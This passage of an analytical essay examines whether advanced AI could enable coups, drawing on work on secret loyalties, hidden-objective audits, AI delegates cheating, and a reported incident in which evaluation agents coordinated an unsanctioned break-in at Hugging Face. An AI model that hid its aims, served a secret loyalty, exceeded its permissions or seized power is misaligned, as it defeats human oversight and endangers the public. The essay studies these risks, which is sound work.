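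Outsiders may not notice if one project crosses the threshold. In Burtsev's model, the acceleration is weak at first and looks like ordinary progress, while a project that hasn't crossed the threshold can improve quickly just by spending more. A rival looking at public test scores could easily mistake one kind of project for the other.

### Whether a lead on tests is a lead in power

So far, public leads have been short. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the highest-scoring model at some point since 2024. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best overall. With lags this short, the growth model gives a dangerous gap only if a is positive and the leader is close to t*.

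Test scores are also a poor measure of power, because a project could lead every test and still lack most of what it would need to defeat a state. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from *broad* ones that matter to the wider economy. AI might advance quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much more slowly at messier work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

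The quantity and quality of AI both matter. A project with the second-best model and ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies and might get more done than the leader. But a small difference in quality could decide a direct contest. If one project's AI can find a flaw in a rival's computers that the rival's own AI misses, scores on a general test will do little to predict who wins. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power if progress accelerated.

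Public scores also leave out models that companies use internally before release. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, discusses an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher's daily AI spending rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the increase came from late July onward. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access around then to the model OpenAI released in early September as GPT-6 Astra.

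If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had the model for about five weeks before outsiders did. With a = 1, adding five weeks to a four-month lag would raise the leader's advantage one month before t* from a factor of 5 to about 6. This applies only if the rival has nothing better in private. If both companies hold their models back for five weeks, the gap between their public models roughly matches the real one. The hidden gap would be much larger if one company kept its best system for its own research for a year while its rivals kept releasing theirs. The rivals might have little evidence of that gap except the company's spending on chips and electricity.

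## AI as a replacement for the people a ruler needs

A company that hid a large lead in AI would still not command any soldiers, police officers or civil servants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could do those people's work, so a very small group, or even one person, could take over a state without persuading many others to help. They think this could happen even in established democracies.

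Rulers today depend on people who can refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, before the third official in line carried out the order. Nixon lost a great deal of public support because of the refusals. If his officials had been obedient AI systems, the first one would have dismissed the prosecutor.

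### What the argument assumes

Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI far more capable than anything that exists today. Their argument uses these premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers at least as well as people can.
2. Leaders can give those systems *singular loyalty*, an openly built-in obedience to one person above any law or institution.
3. Somebody can give them *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.
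4. A few people can have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A plotter needs capable AI but might need only one of the other three factors. Either kind of loyalty matters once armies and governments rely on AI for important work. Exclusive access could help sooner, because a plotter could use the AI to plan, hack or design weapons before any ministry had installed it.

The paper supports the claim about labour with a rough calculation. It forecasts that the largest AI company in 2030 will have enough chips for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion people. Machines can also work almost five times as many hours a year as the average American, which raises the range to 5 million to 50 billion workers.

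About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development. One company would have a quarter as much labour as all of them at the bottom of the range and 2,500 times as much at the top, which Davidson and colleagues favour. But the calculation only measures how much work the chips could do if someone had already built AI as good as a human expert. Physical work would also require better robots, since today's can't do most of what a soldier or a mechanic does. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production.

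AI systems could become loyal to a single person without anybody planning a coup. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. Davidson told Filan that, under current American law, it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

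An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while serving someone else, like a spy. The loyalty could spread, because AI systems would help build their successors. Methods for detecting secret loyalties will improve, but auditors could still miss them if they have weaker AI than the company they are auditing or cannot see enough of its models and training data.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the point about access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not inspect its workings or its training data, failed. The hidden aim was much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would have to guide a system's behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. In 2025 Davidson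 and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

Exclusive access could develop within a company as well as between companies. Hundreds of employees now have access to their company's best models because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, executives could restrict access to themselves. A chief executive might demand to use the models without monitoring, claiming it would make him more productive, and a head of state could demand the same, citing national security.

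### Presidents, executives and generals

Heads of state, leaders of AI projects and senior military officials are best placed to attempt such a coup. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many of them would want to. In the scenarios they find most plausible, someone starts by seeking a moderate amount of power and only later sees a chance to gain much more.

| Who | What they already have | What they still need | Who could stop them |
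| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of state | Legal command of the army and ministries | AI that puts their orders above the law | Courts, legislators, officials and AI suppliers |
| Head of an AI company | The strongest models, months before anyone else | Armed force, and years of secrecy | Employees, auditors and military security staff |
| Senior officer | Troops and weapons | Influence over how the army's AI behaves | Other commanders, and the people who buy and test the AI |

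A company's leaders have the best access to AI, but they face a much higher technical hurdle than a president does. A president can claim a legitimate reason for each step and defeat his opponents as he goes. An executive who relied on an AI model's secret loyalty would have to worry about being caught later. Davidson told Filan that if anybody had kept a copy of the model, a new test might expose the loyalty five years after the company trained it.

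The executive would also need control of the weapons. Davidson expects an automated army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in many kinds of equipment, rather than one model in identical robot soldiers. Contractors would review the designs, and the army would already be looking for foreign tampering. He doesn't know whether anyone could keep hidden control of a system this complicated, which he thinks gives some grounds for hope. He is more pessimistic about countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers have already completed perhaps half the steps of an executive coup.

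A plotter with much better AI than anyone else could also bypass the army's suppliers. He might hack into military robots already in service, or design and manufacture his own weapons without human engineers who could report him. In either case, he might need only a small part of the country's forces, as in an ordinary coup. Davidson told Filan that 10% of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

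### A hundred accomplices and a million copies

Every extra accomplice is another person who might talk. Suppose that each of *n* accomplices independently exposes a plot with probability 2%. The plot then stays secret with probability

0.98^*n*.

If each accomplice independently has a 2% chance of leaking a plot, the chance of keeping it secret is 90% with five accomplices, about 50% with 34, and 13% with a hundred. If a plotter could replace 95 of his hundred accomplices with machines that never leaked it, his chance of keeping the secret would rise from 13% to 90%.

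AI systems might also expose a plot. But copies of one model have had the same training, so if one copy refuses an order, most of the others will probably refuse it too. Giving each copy an independent 2% chance of exposing the plot, and multiplying as before, would therefore overstate the risk that a large AI workforce leaks it. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that every copy would expose the plot and a 98% chance that none would.

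| Number of helpers | Plot stays secret: independent people | Plot stays secret: identical copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion | 0.98 |

Real copies would fall somewhere between the two columns, because they would see different documents and receive different instructions, and a model's answers vary partly at random. If each copy that saw the evidence had an independent 2% chance of reporting the plot, at least one of a thousand such copies would almost certainly do so. The plotter therefore needs a model whose copies behave alike and almost never report him.

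Similarity between military AI systems can also protect the state. A general who wants to shell the parliament may find one battalion in a large human army that will do it. If the same model controls every weapon and reliably refuses, no other unit will do it either. So an army that runs on one model might be impossible to corrupt or might change sides all at once, depending on what the model's developers did years earlier.

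A plotter may be able to find out in advance whether an AI army would support him. Davidson and colleagues note that much of the work of staging a coup today lies in discovering who would support it, and that anyone who could reliably predict this for AI systems would run far less risk. Testing a private copy of a model is much safer than sounding out a colonel, which can get a plotter arrested, unless someone else reads the model's logs.

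### Whether the systems would obey

Some developers have told their models not to help with seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Like Davidson and colleagues, the company worries about AI replacing people who could refuse to take part, so it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or an official might. However, the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

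Training does not always produce the behaviour that such documents describe. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people delegate a task in which the delegate could earn them money by lying about the roll of a die. When told to cheat as much as possible, language models were far more likely to comply than human delegates, who often refused. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Lying about a die roll is much less serious than treason, and the models in the study are old by now. Still, the result counts against assuming that an AI official will have the scruples of the person it replaces.

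Even a model that would refuse to help with a coup may fail to detect one. Davidson told Filan that a surveillance state depends on many narrow tasks. A model that matches faces in a crowd to names on a list may have no information about whether the names belong to missing children or to opposition activists. Companies also keep versions of their models with few restrictions for internal research, and an executive who can use one of those doesn't need to get past the public model's refusals.

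AI systems can also do things that nobody asked for. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published that August, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

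A plotter would not want AI agents that break into another company's computers out of curiosity about a test. But the incident also weakens the hope that large numbers of agents will keep one another in check, because the attack succeeded even though about 500 agents stayed out of it. The agents' choices were also not independent, since they could read what the others had posted. Nobody ordered the attack, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would respond to a leader who ordered them to overthrow a government.

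### Whether the plotter would stay in charge

If AI systems don't reliably follow instructions, a plotter who relies on them may end up under their control. Filan argued to Davidson that a company that succeeds in giving an AI a secret loyalty has shown that the AI can hide its aims. The company should then worry that the AI is also hiding aims from the company, and that it will keep any power it wins. Filan added that the heads of AI companies already live comfortably, so even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to an AI should deter them from trying.

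Davidson answered that an AI able to deceive isn't necessarily inclined to. A company could train its AI to pass outsiders' tests, while checking it with better tests of its own that the AI hadn't been trained to pass. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can conceal their own aims, because a huge research effort can work out how to hide something long before a single system can do it alone. And if a company already thinks an AI is safe enough to sell, he doesn't see why making it loyal to the company's leaders should make it seem much more dangerous.

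Filan replied that a company planning a coup also has to get its AI into the army and the government, probably faster than its rivals do, which makes it more dangerous if the AI has aims of its own. Davidson said he hadn't thought of this and agreed that it offered some hope. He still worried that companies would spread their systems everywhere anyway, because they wouldn't be very concerned about losing control.

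After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is harder for any developer to be that unconcerned. Its agents might obey in every test and then behave differently in a crisis that nobody can rehearse. But the risk can deter only people who take it seriously, and someone willing to overthrow a government may be unusually tolerant of risk. Whether the AI is loyal also matters less to everyone else than to the plotter, because the old government could fall either way. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup using AI with secret aims of its own might well succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

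### Who had the strongest systems in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to keep their best hacking tools from the public. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, mostly to find and repair weaknesses in important software. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI would restrict the full capabilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

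OpenAI has good reason not to sell these tools to everybody, because some of the buyers would be criminals. But Davidson and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which fear of misuse leaves a few people with capabilities that nobody else has. They think the worst case is for only one actor to have access. They propose giving new cyber capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, and having several independent bodies monitor how those people use them.

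By that standard, the releases of 2026 were better than total secrecy, because outsiders did get access. More than one company also had strong hacking models, so none had a monopoly. But the risk of a coup depends less on the number of outside testers than on who inside the company can use the unrestricted model and whether anyone independent can see what they do with it. An executive with a private, unmonitored copy would still have the kind of exclusive access that matters for a coup, even if a hundred banks were using a weaker version to fix their software.

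### Machines in place of soldiers

Armies have automated far too little for a ruler to do without soldiers. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people fly most of them, and the software on some drones steers only the last part of the flight. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Operators controlled the machines from a distance, and other people had to repair, load and transport them, so this kind of automation moves soldiers away from the front but still depends on them.

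American policy does not rule out going further. A Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets or specify how many people must exercise that judgment. An officer who approves a thousand drone strikes with one command is using human judgment, but is also the only person left who can refuse.

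In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set such limits. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

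Surveillance and autonomous weapons are the two uses that would do most to free a ruler from depending on police officers and soldiers, although neither side was arguing about a coup. Anthropic's refusal resembled that of Nixon's attorney general and had a similar weakness, because the government could turn to another supplier, just as Nixon turned to the next official. Replacing Anthropic would have been harder if every capable supplier had insisted on the same terms in a binding contract.

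Davidson and colleagues' own concerns also support one of the Pentagon's arguments. If a company can veto what an elected government does with its army, the company's executives have gained power too. Davidson and colleagues recommend contracts that give both sides real bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous projects. Such a contract would make it harder for either side to act alone, but it would not stop them from acting together.

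### Rules, auditors and rival suppliers

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people a say. It recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into models. Independent teams should search models for these loyalties and try to break the companies' defences. Security measures should bind even the most senior executives. Companies should tell employees, legislators from every major party and outside auditors what their best systems can do and who is using them.

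The authors suggest that no one person in an army should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Different officers could each command a small group of machines, or a large group could be allowed to act only after several people had approved the order. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. They also want an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

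They recommend buying military AI from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI projects. This would make it less likely that a plotter controls the whole army, but more likely that some of its systems are disloyal. Suppose that each supplier independently has a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty in its systems. With one supplier, the chance that a plotter controls the whole army is 10%. With three equal suppliers, it falls to at most 0.1%, because all three sets of systems would have to serve the same plotter. But the chance that at least one set is disloyal rises to 27%.

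Having three suppliers for an army's AI systems instead of one is much safer if the loyal two-thirds of the army will fight back against a coup. It is more dangerous if a third of the army can win while the rest stands idle, because corrupting any one supplier would then be enough. Using several suppliers therefore protects against a coup only if there is also a rule for what loyal systems should do during one. Such a rule is hard to write, because a system that resists whenever it detects a coup could start a civil war by mistake, or a plotter might trick it into attacking the legitimate government.

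Somebody also has to decide what the rules mean. Davidson and colleagues consider training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but that would give the writers enormous power, since they might have intentions that no one else could find in the text. If the AI deferred to a committee instead, the committee could stage the coup. An army today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but the AI would obey the committee. If the AI interpreted the text itself, somebody might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't choose between these options, but recommend testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

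A determined leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking power. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think no one person could remove certain others, such as limits that suppliers enforce through the technology itself. They also argue that leaders have a reason to agree to strong protections now, while none of them knows who would be able to stage a coup. That argument may not persuade someone who already expects to win the race for the best AI.

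### Keeping power with fewer people

With enough capable machines, a ruler who had seized power could break strikes and then replace his own supporters. Davidson and colleagues think that this could make a new regime unusually stable, and that eventually even the ruler's closest allies might have no leverage over him.

A plotter's allies may foresee that he will replace them with machines. Plotters already struggle to make promises that officers believe, and one who will soon have no use for officers can't credibly offer them a place in the new government. Automation could therefore make accomplices harder to recruit, unless the plotter pays them in advance or they don't realise what the machines will be able to do. This problem is smaller for a president who is already in office and can replace officials one department at a time.

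The best evidence on how AI affects a regime's control over its population comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. They identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

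Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the police bought it for places where they expected trouble. Places with more AI might therefore have more unrest, even if the AI was suppressing it. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police can't control. Some combinations of rain, thunder, wind and other conditions make local unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers tested whether the same conditions led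 to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the combined stock cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes, such as running hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the result reflects better-run local governments.

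The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it passes only a lenient statistical test. The police chose where to buy the AI, so even if the weather is random, some other difference between those places could explain part of the result. The study also measures unrest, not whether the regime survives. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

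Their figures on police hiring bear more directly on how many people a ruler needs. A year after a local police department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The AI had apparently replaced some of the people who watch the streets, but the police still needed staff to interpret its output.

The purchases also strengthened the industry that supplied them. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and many of these were for commercial customers. A government that buys AI to control its population may therefore be able to buy better AI later without paying for all of the research.

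*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, compares whole regimes using expert ratings of how heavily governments censor the internet, monitor people online and shut down networks. Of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. Autocracies that relied on digital repression also faced a lower risk of protest.

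This comparison can't show that the technology kept the survivors in power, because rich governments with well-organised security services can afford more digital repression and would probably have lasted longer than others even without it. Most of the period was also before police widely used AI, so the results concern censorship and monitoring more than facial recognition, and they don't cover robots.

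Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also found governments that increased digital repression tended to increase torture and the killing of opponents. One likely reason is that better surveillance helps the police work out whom to arrest. Those governments still needed people to make the arrests and guard the prisons, and rulers will keep needing them until robots can do that work.

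## Technologies that spread power or strengthen resistance

The arguments so far that technology concentrates power have mostly concerned how it helps the group that gets it first. But rivals copy inventions and governments buy them in bulk, so a ruler who replaces his police with robots still has to worry about who else can get robots. Some inventions also protect people more than they threaten them, and phones and cameras make plots harder to hide. If these effects are strong enough, advanced technology will make it harder for a small group to seize power.

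### Rivals copy what works

Few states have kept a decisive weapon to themselves for long. The Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire secret for centuries, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and AI companies have usually matched one another's public models within months. Even before rivals catch up, an officer has less reason to back a plotter with the world's best AI if he expects the other side to have something as good within months.

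The main reply is that a short lead may be enough to stop everyone else from catching up. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines OpenBrain and its Chinese rival spending 2028 absorbing or crushing their competitors. Almost all new technology would then come from two centres, which could make a deal and cut out the rest of the world.

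When foreign governments copy a technology, that may do nothing to help a ruler's own subjects. A Chinese copy of an American AI system wouldn't help Americans whose president used the original against them.

### Governments buy the same tools

A group outside the state usually has far fewer people and far less money than the government it wants to overthrow. Suppose fighting power is resources multiplied by the quality of the tools. A group with a thousandth of the government's resources but tools 50 times as good has a twentieth of the government's power. Once the government has the same tools, the group is back to a thousandth. On this view, a new technology gives outsiders a brief opportunity at most.

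Myanmar's civil war is a good test because both sides have used cheap drones. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance fighters adapted commercial drones to drop small bombs. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked the army's outposts across northern Shan State, often bombing them from drones before sending in infantry. The alliance captured well over a hundred positions within weeks. In January 2024 more than 2,000 of the army's soldiers surrendered in the town of Laukkai.

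The army then bought large numbers of drones from abroad, trained units to fly them and used jammers against the rebels' drones. China tightened its controls on drone exports, which hurt buyers who couldn't purchase through a government. In October 2025 the army retook Kyaukme, which rebels had captured the year before. The town is on the main trade route to China.

Drones were only part of the reason. The army had also begun conscription in 2024 and had jets throughout, and China pressed the northern rebels to stop fighting. Still, the order of events fits the argument about resources. The weaker side adopted drones first and gained from them for about a year, and then the stronger side bought more of them. Drones did not give either side control of the whole country.

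Many of the people who might try to seize power already belong to the government. A president planning a self-coup benefits from the state's superior resources, and so does a general who commands the drone units. Those resources are therefore a good reason to worry less about rebels and technology companies, but not about presidents or generals.

### Building for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can influence whether technology concentrates or spreads power by choosing what to build. His proposal, *d/acc* (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He first set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

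Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that free government thrives where defence is easy, as in Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of the valley states. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

He defends each part of the proposal by describing what would happen without it. If people spread every technology widely but ignore defence, they may avoid one particular dictator, but attacking stays easy, and someone can pose as a protector and then stay in power. If a central authority runs the defences, that authority can become the danger. If everyone agrees to slow down, whoever cheats gets ahead.

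Medieval castles are an awkward case for Buterin because they were excellent defences but also helped lords dominate the peasants outside. He says he wants the Swiss kind of defence and not the feudal kind, but which kind people get depends largely on price. A defence that only governments can afford will make governments safer, including any that recently seized power.

Buterin also suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies each signed an approval every week. One set of signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories couldn't keep their friends' machines running while switching off everyone else's. This would be a powerful way to resist a leading project, but enforcement would be its weakness. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces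 from safety rules, and a state that made its own chips could leave out the signature requirement.

In July 2025 Buterin applied his ideas to the scenario *AI 2027*. In its worse ending, an AI system releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in 2030, and drones kill the survivors. The attacker is an AI, but a small group with an equally powerful and obedient system would face the same defences. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one side miraculous technology and leaves everybody else's defences roughly where they are now. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

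Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, and an outbreak would stop growing. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the total reduction, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold reduction. He doesn't promise that defenders would win outright, but he thinks a good chance of partial failure might deter an attacker who already has a comfortable position to lose.

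Buterin's defences work only if local authorities outside the attacker's control run physical security, and if the attacker can neither hack all of them at once nor persuade people that they need no protection. He is optimistic about preventing hacking because software developers could use AI to find bugs before releasing a program. His evidence is a graph of falling bug rates from an AI research tool, which is thin support for such an important step. To counter persuasion, he wants everyone to have a personal AI that checks what other AIs tell them.

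Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival with good AI could counter any one weapon, but he doubts that such a rival would still exist. He thinks even a six-month lead is probably too large, and would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the best. Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems tolerable when building physical infrastructure, and taking over, would take years. That is persuasive for robot armies and air filters, but less so for hacking, where an attacker could do the damage in days.

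Kokotajlo also points out that surviving an attack is different from winning a war. France might have an unhackable power grid and still lose to a huge robot army built in the United States and China. Buterin's best defences would make it hard to kill everybody, but a group that wants to rule needs most people alive.

### Watching the people in charge

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cheap cameras would soon be everywhere, and that freedom would depend on who could look through them. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can, and there are cameras inside the police station too. Plotters in the second city would find it very hard to gather their forces unnoticed.

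South Korea came close to Brin's second city, where citizens can watch the authorities, on the night of 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and asked people to join him, and thousands did. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers, some of whom had climbed the fence to get in, voted unanimously to end martial law. Before dawn, Yoon agreed to lift it.

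If a coup is a coordination game, live video is useful because everyone sees the same thing and knows that others have seen it. An officer watching on the night President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea could tell that parliament was still working, and could guess that other officers had noticed. But the Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit for the failure of martial law to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Exposure helped because the people Yoon depended on could hold back, and it would have been much less likely to deter obedient robots.

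The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with Brin in a 2008 essay for *Wired*, arguing that seeing the same information doesn't make people equal. A police officer who checks your identity card can look up your record and arrest you, while you gain very little from seeing his. In China, unrest became less likely where the police had bought facial-recognition technology, which supports Schneier's argument.

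Cameras are also little use against a plot inside a computer, because nobody can film a secret loyalty.

### Aum Shinrikyo had everything except a country

Spreading a dangerous capability can make it harder for anyone to rule and easier for somebody to do enormous harm. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method that would let an ordinary person or small group cause a catastrophe. Say each group with such a recipe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of using it in a given year. With ten groups, the yearly chance that at least one uses it is 0.1%. With 10,000 groups, it is 63%. (Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis begins from the same worry.)

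The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, chemical weapons and a plan to rule. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had thousands of followers in Japan and more in Russia, including well-trained chemists and biologists. In 1990 he and 24 other members ran for parliament and lost badly. The cult then turned to weapons. It bought a Russian military helicopter, tried to manufacture assault rifles and built a plant designed to produce sarin, a nerve agent, by the tonne. In 1994 it organised itself into ministries like those of the Japanese government, and its leaders drafted a constitution for a state under Asahara's rule. Nielsen describes the cult's aim as killing nearly all humans, which fits Asahara's preaching of a coming Armageddon but leaves out these preparations to govern.

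Aum's weapons programme achieved much less than its budget might suggest. Its anthrax harmed nobody because the cult had used a vaccine strain. The sarin plant never worked as designed, but in June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges hearing a case against it, and killed eight people. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that terrorists would probably find chemical weapons easier to obtain than biological ones.

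On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the cult hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, the cult made a small, impure batch. Five members punctured bags of it on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

Two days after the attack, some 2,500 police officers raided the cult's buildings, and in May they found Asahara hiding in one of them. No ministry had changed sides, and no army unit had joined him, although Aum had recruited some serving soldiers. Attacking train passengers gave Aum no control over the government. Aum had named its own ministers, but they ran no tax offices or courts, and the attack gave the officials who did run Japan a strong reason to work together against the cult.

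More sarin would have killed more people, but it would not have given Aum the means to govern. Aum could perhaps have destroyed the government by releasing tonnes of it over central Tokyo, but it would then have had to rule a country full of people who hated it, and the country's army and powerful ally would have survived the attack. Nielsen thinks weapons like those Aum wanted are probably far easier to develop today. He also imagines a group like Aum controlling obedient superhuman AI. That would be a different kind of danger, because AI able to replace soldiers and administrators could do the work that Aum lacked the people to do.

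### Who gains from better hacking tools

The best-studied cyberattack suggests that hacking is less useful to small groups than it looks, even though it needs no factory and can be done from another continent. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons slightly increase the advantage of the strong over the weak, because an attack like Stuxnet takes so much intelligence, testing and expertise. Rebecca Slayton estimated in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. She also argued that the balance depends on the skill of the organisations involved, so the claim that "cyber favours attack" is too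 general to be true or false.

Small groups can still cause expensive trouble. In 2021 a criminal gang broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. The gang gained no political power and said it didn't want any.

Lindsay and Slayton wrote before AI could do much of the expert work. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (2026) argues that competitors and eventually the public will get similar models, and that fewer people will be needed for targeted political disruption. In its example, a small group with early access finds weak points in politically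 important systems and attacks them during a disputed election or succession. Trust and coordination break down, and the group uses allies in the bureaucracy or security services to claim authority, while defenders without the same tools struggle to respond.

The post claims that Mythos makes the early steps more plausible, up to the disruption itself. The later steps still require allies in key positions. Hackers could do the job of the platoon that once captured the radio station, which might matter a lot in the hours when officers are choosing sides, but they couldn't replace the officers. Another post, *The coup that arrived early*, goes too far in suggesting that the present has begun to resemble the threats described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Exclusive access to a hacking model is only one part of that report's argument, and no army yet runs on AI that a hacker could turn against the state.

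A commenter on the first post thinks the greater danger is keeping Mythos locked up. The commenter argues that a unique asset attracts people who want to seize it, as the radio station did in Libya's 1969 coup. Secret security flaws are more valuable when few people can find them, and they would quickly lose that value if overworked defenders everywhere could find them too. The commenter, who claims some experience of hacking, adds that young people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems. If so, Mythos changes less than either side of the argument thinks.

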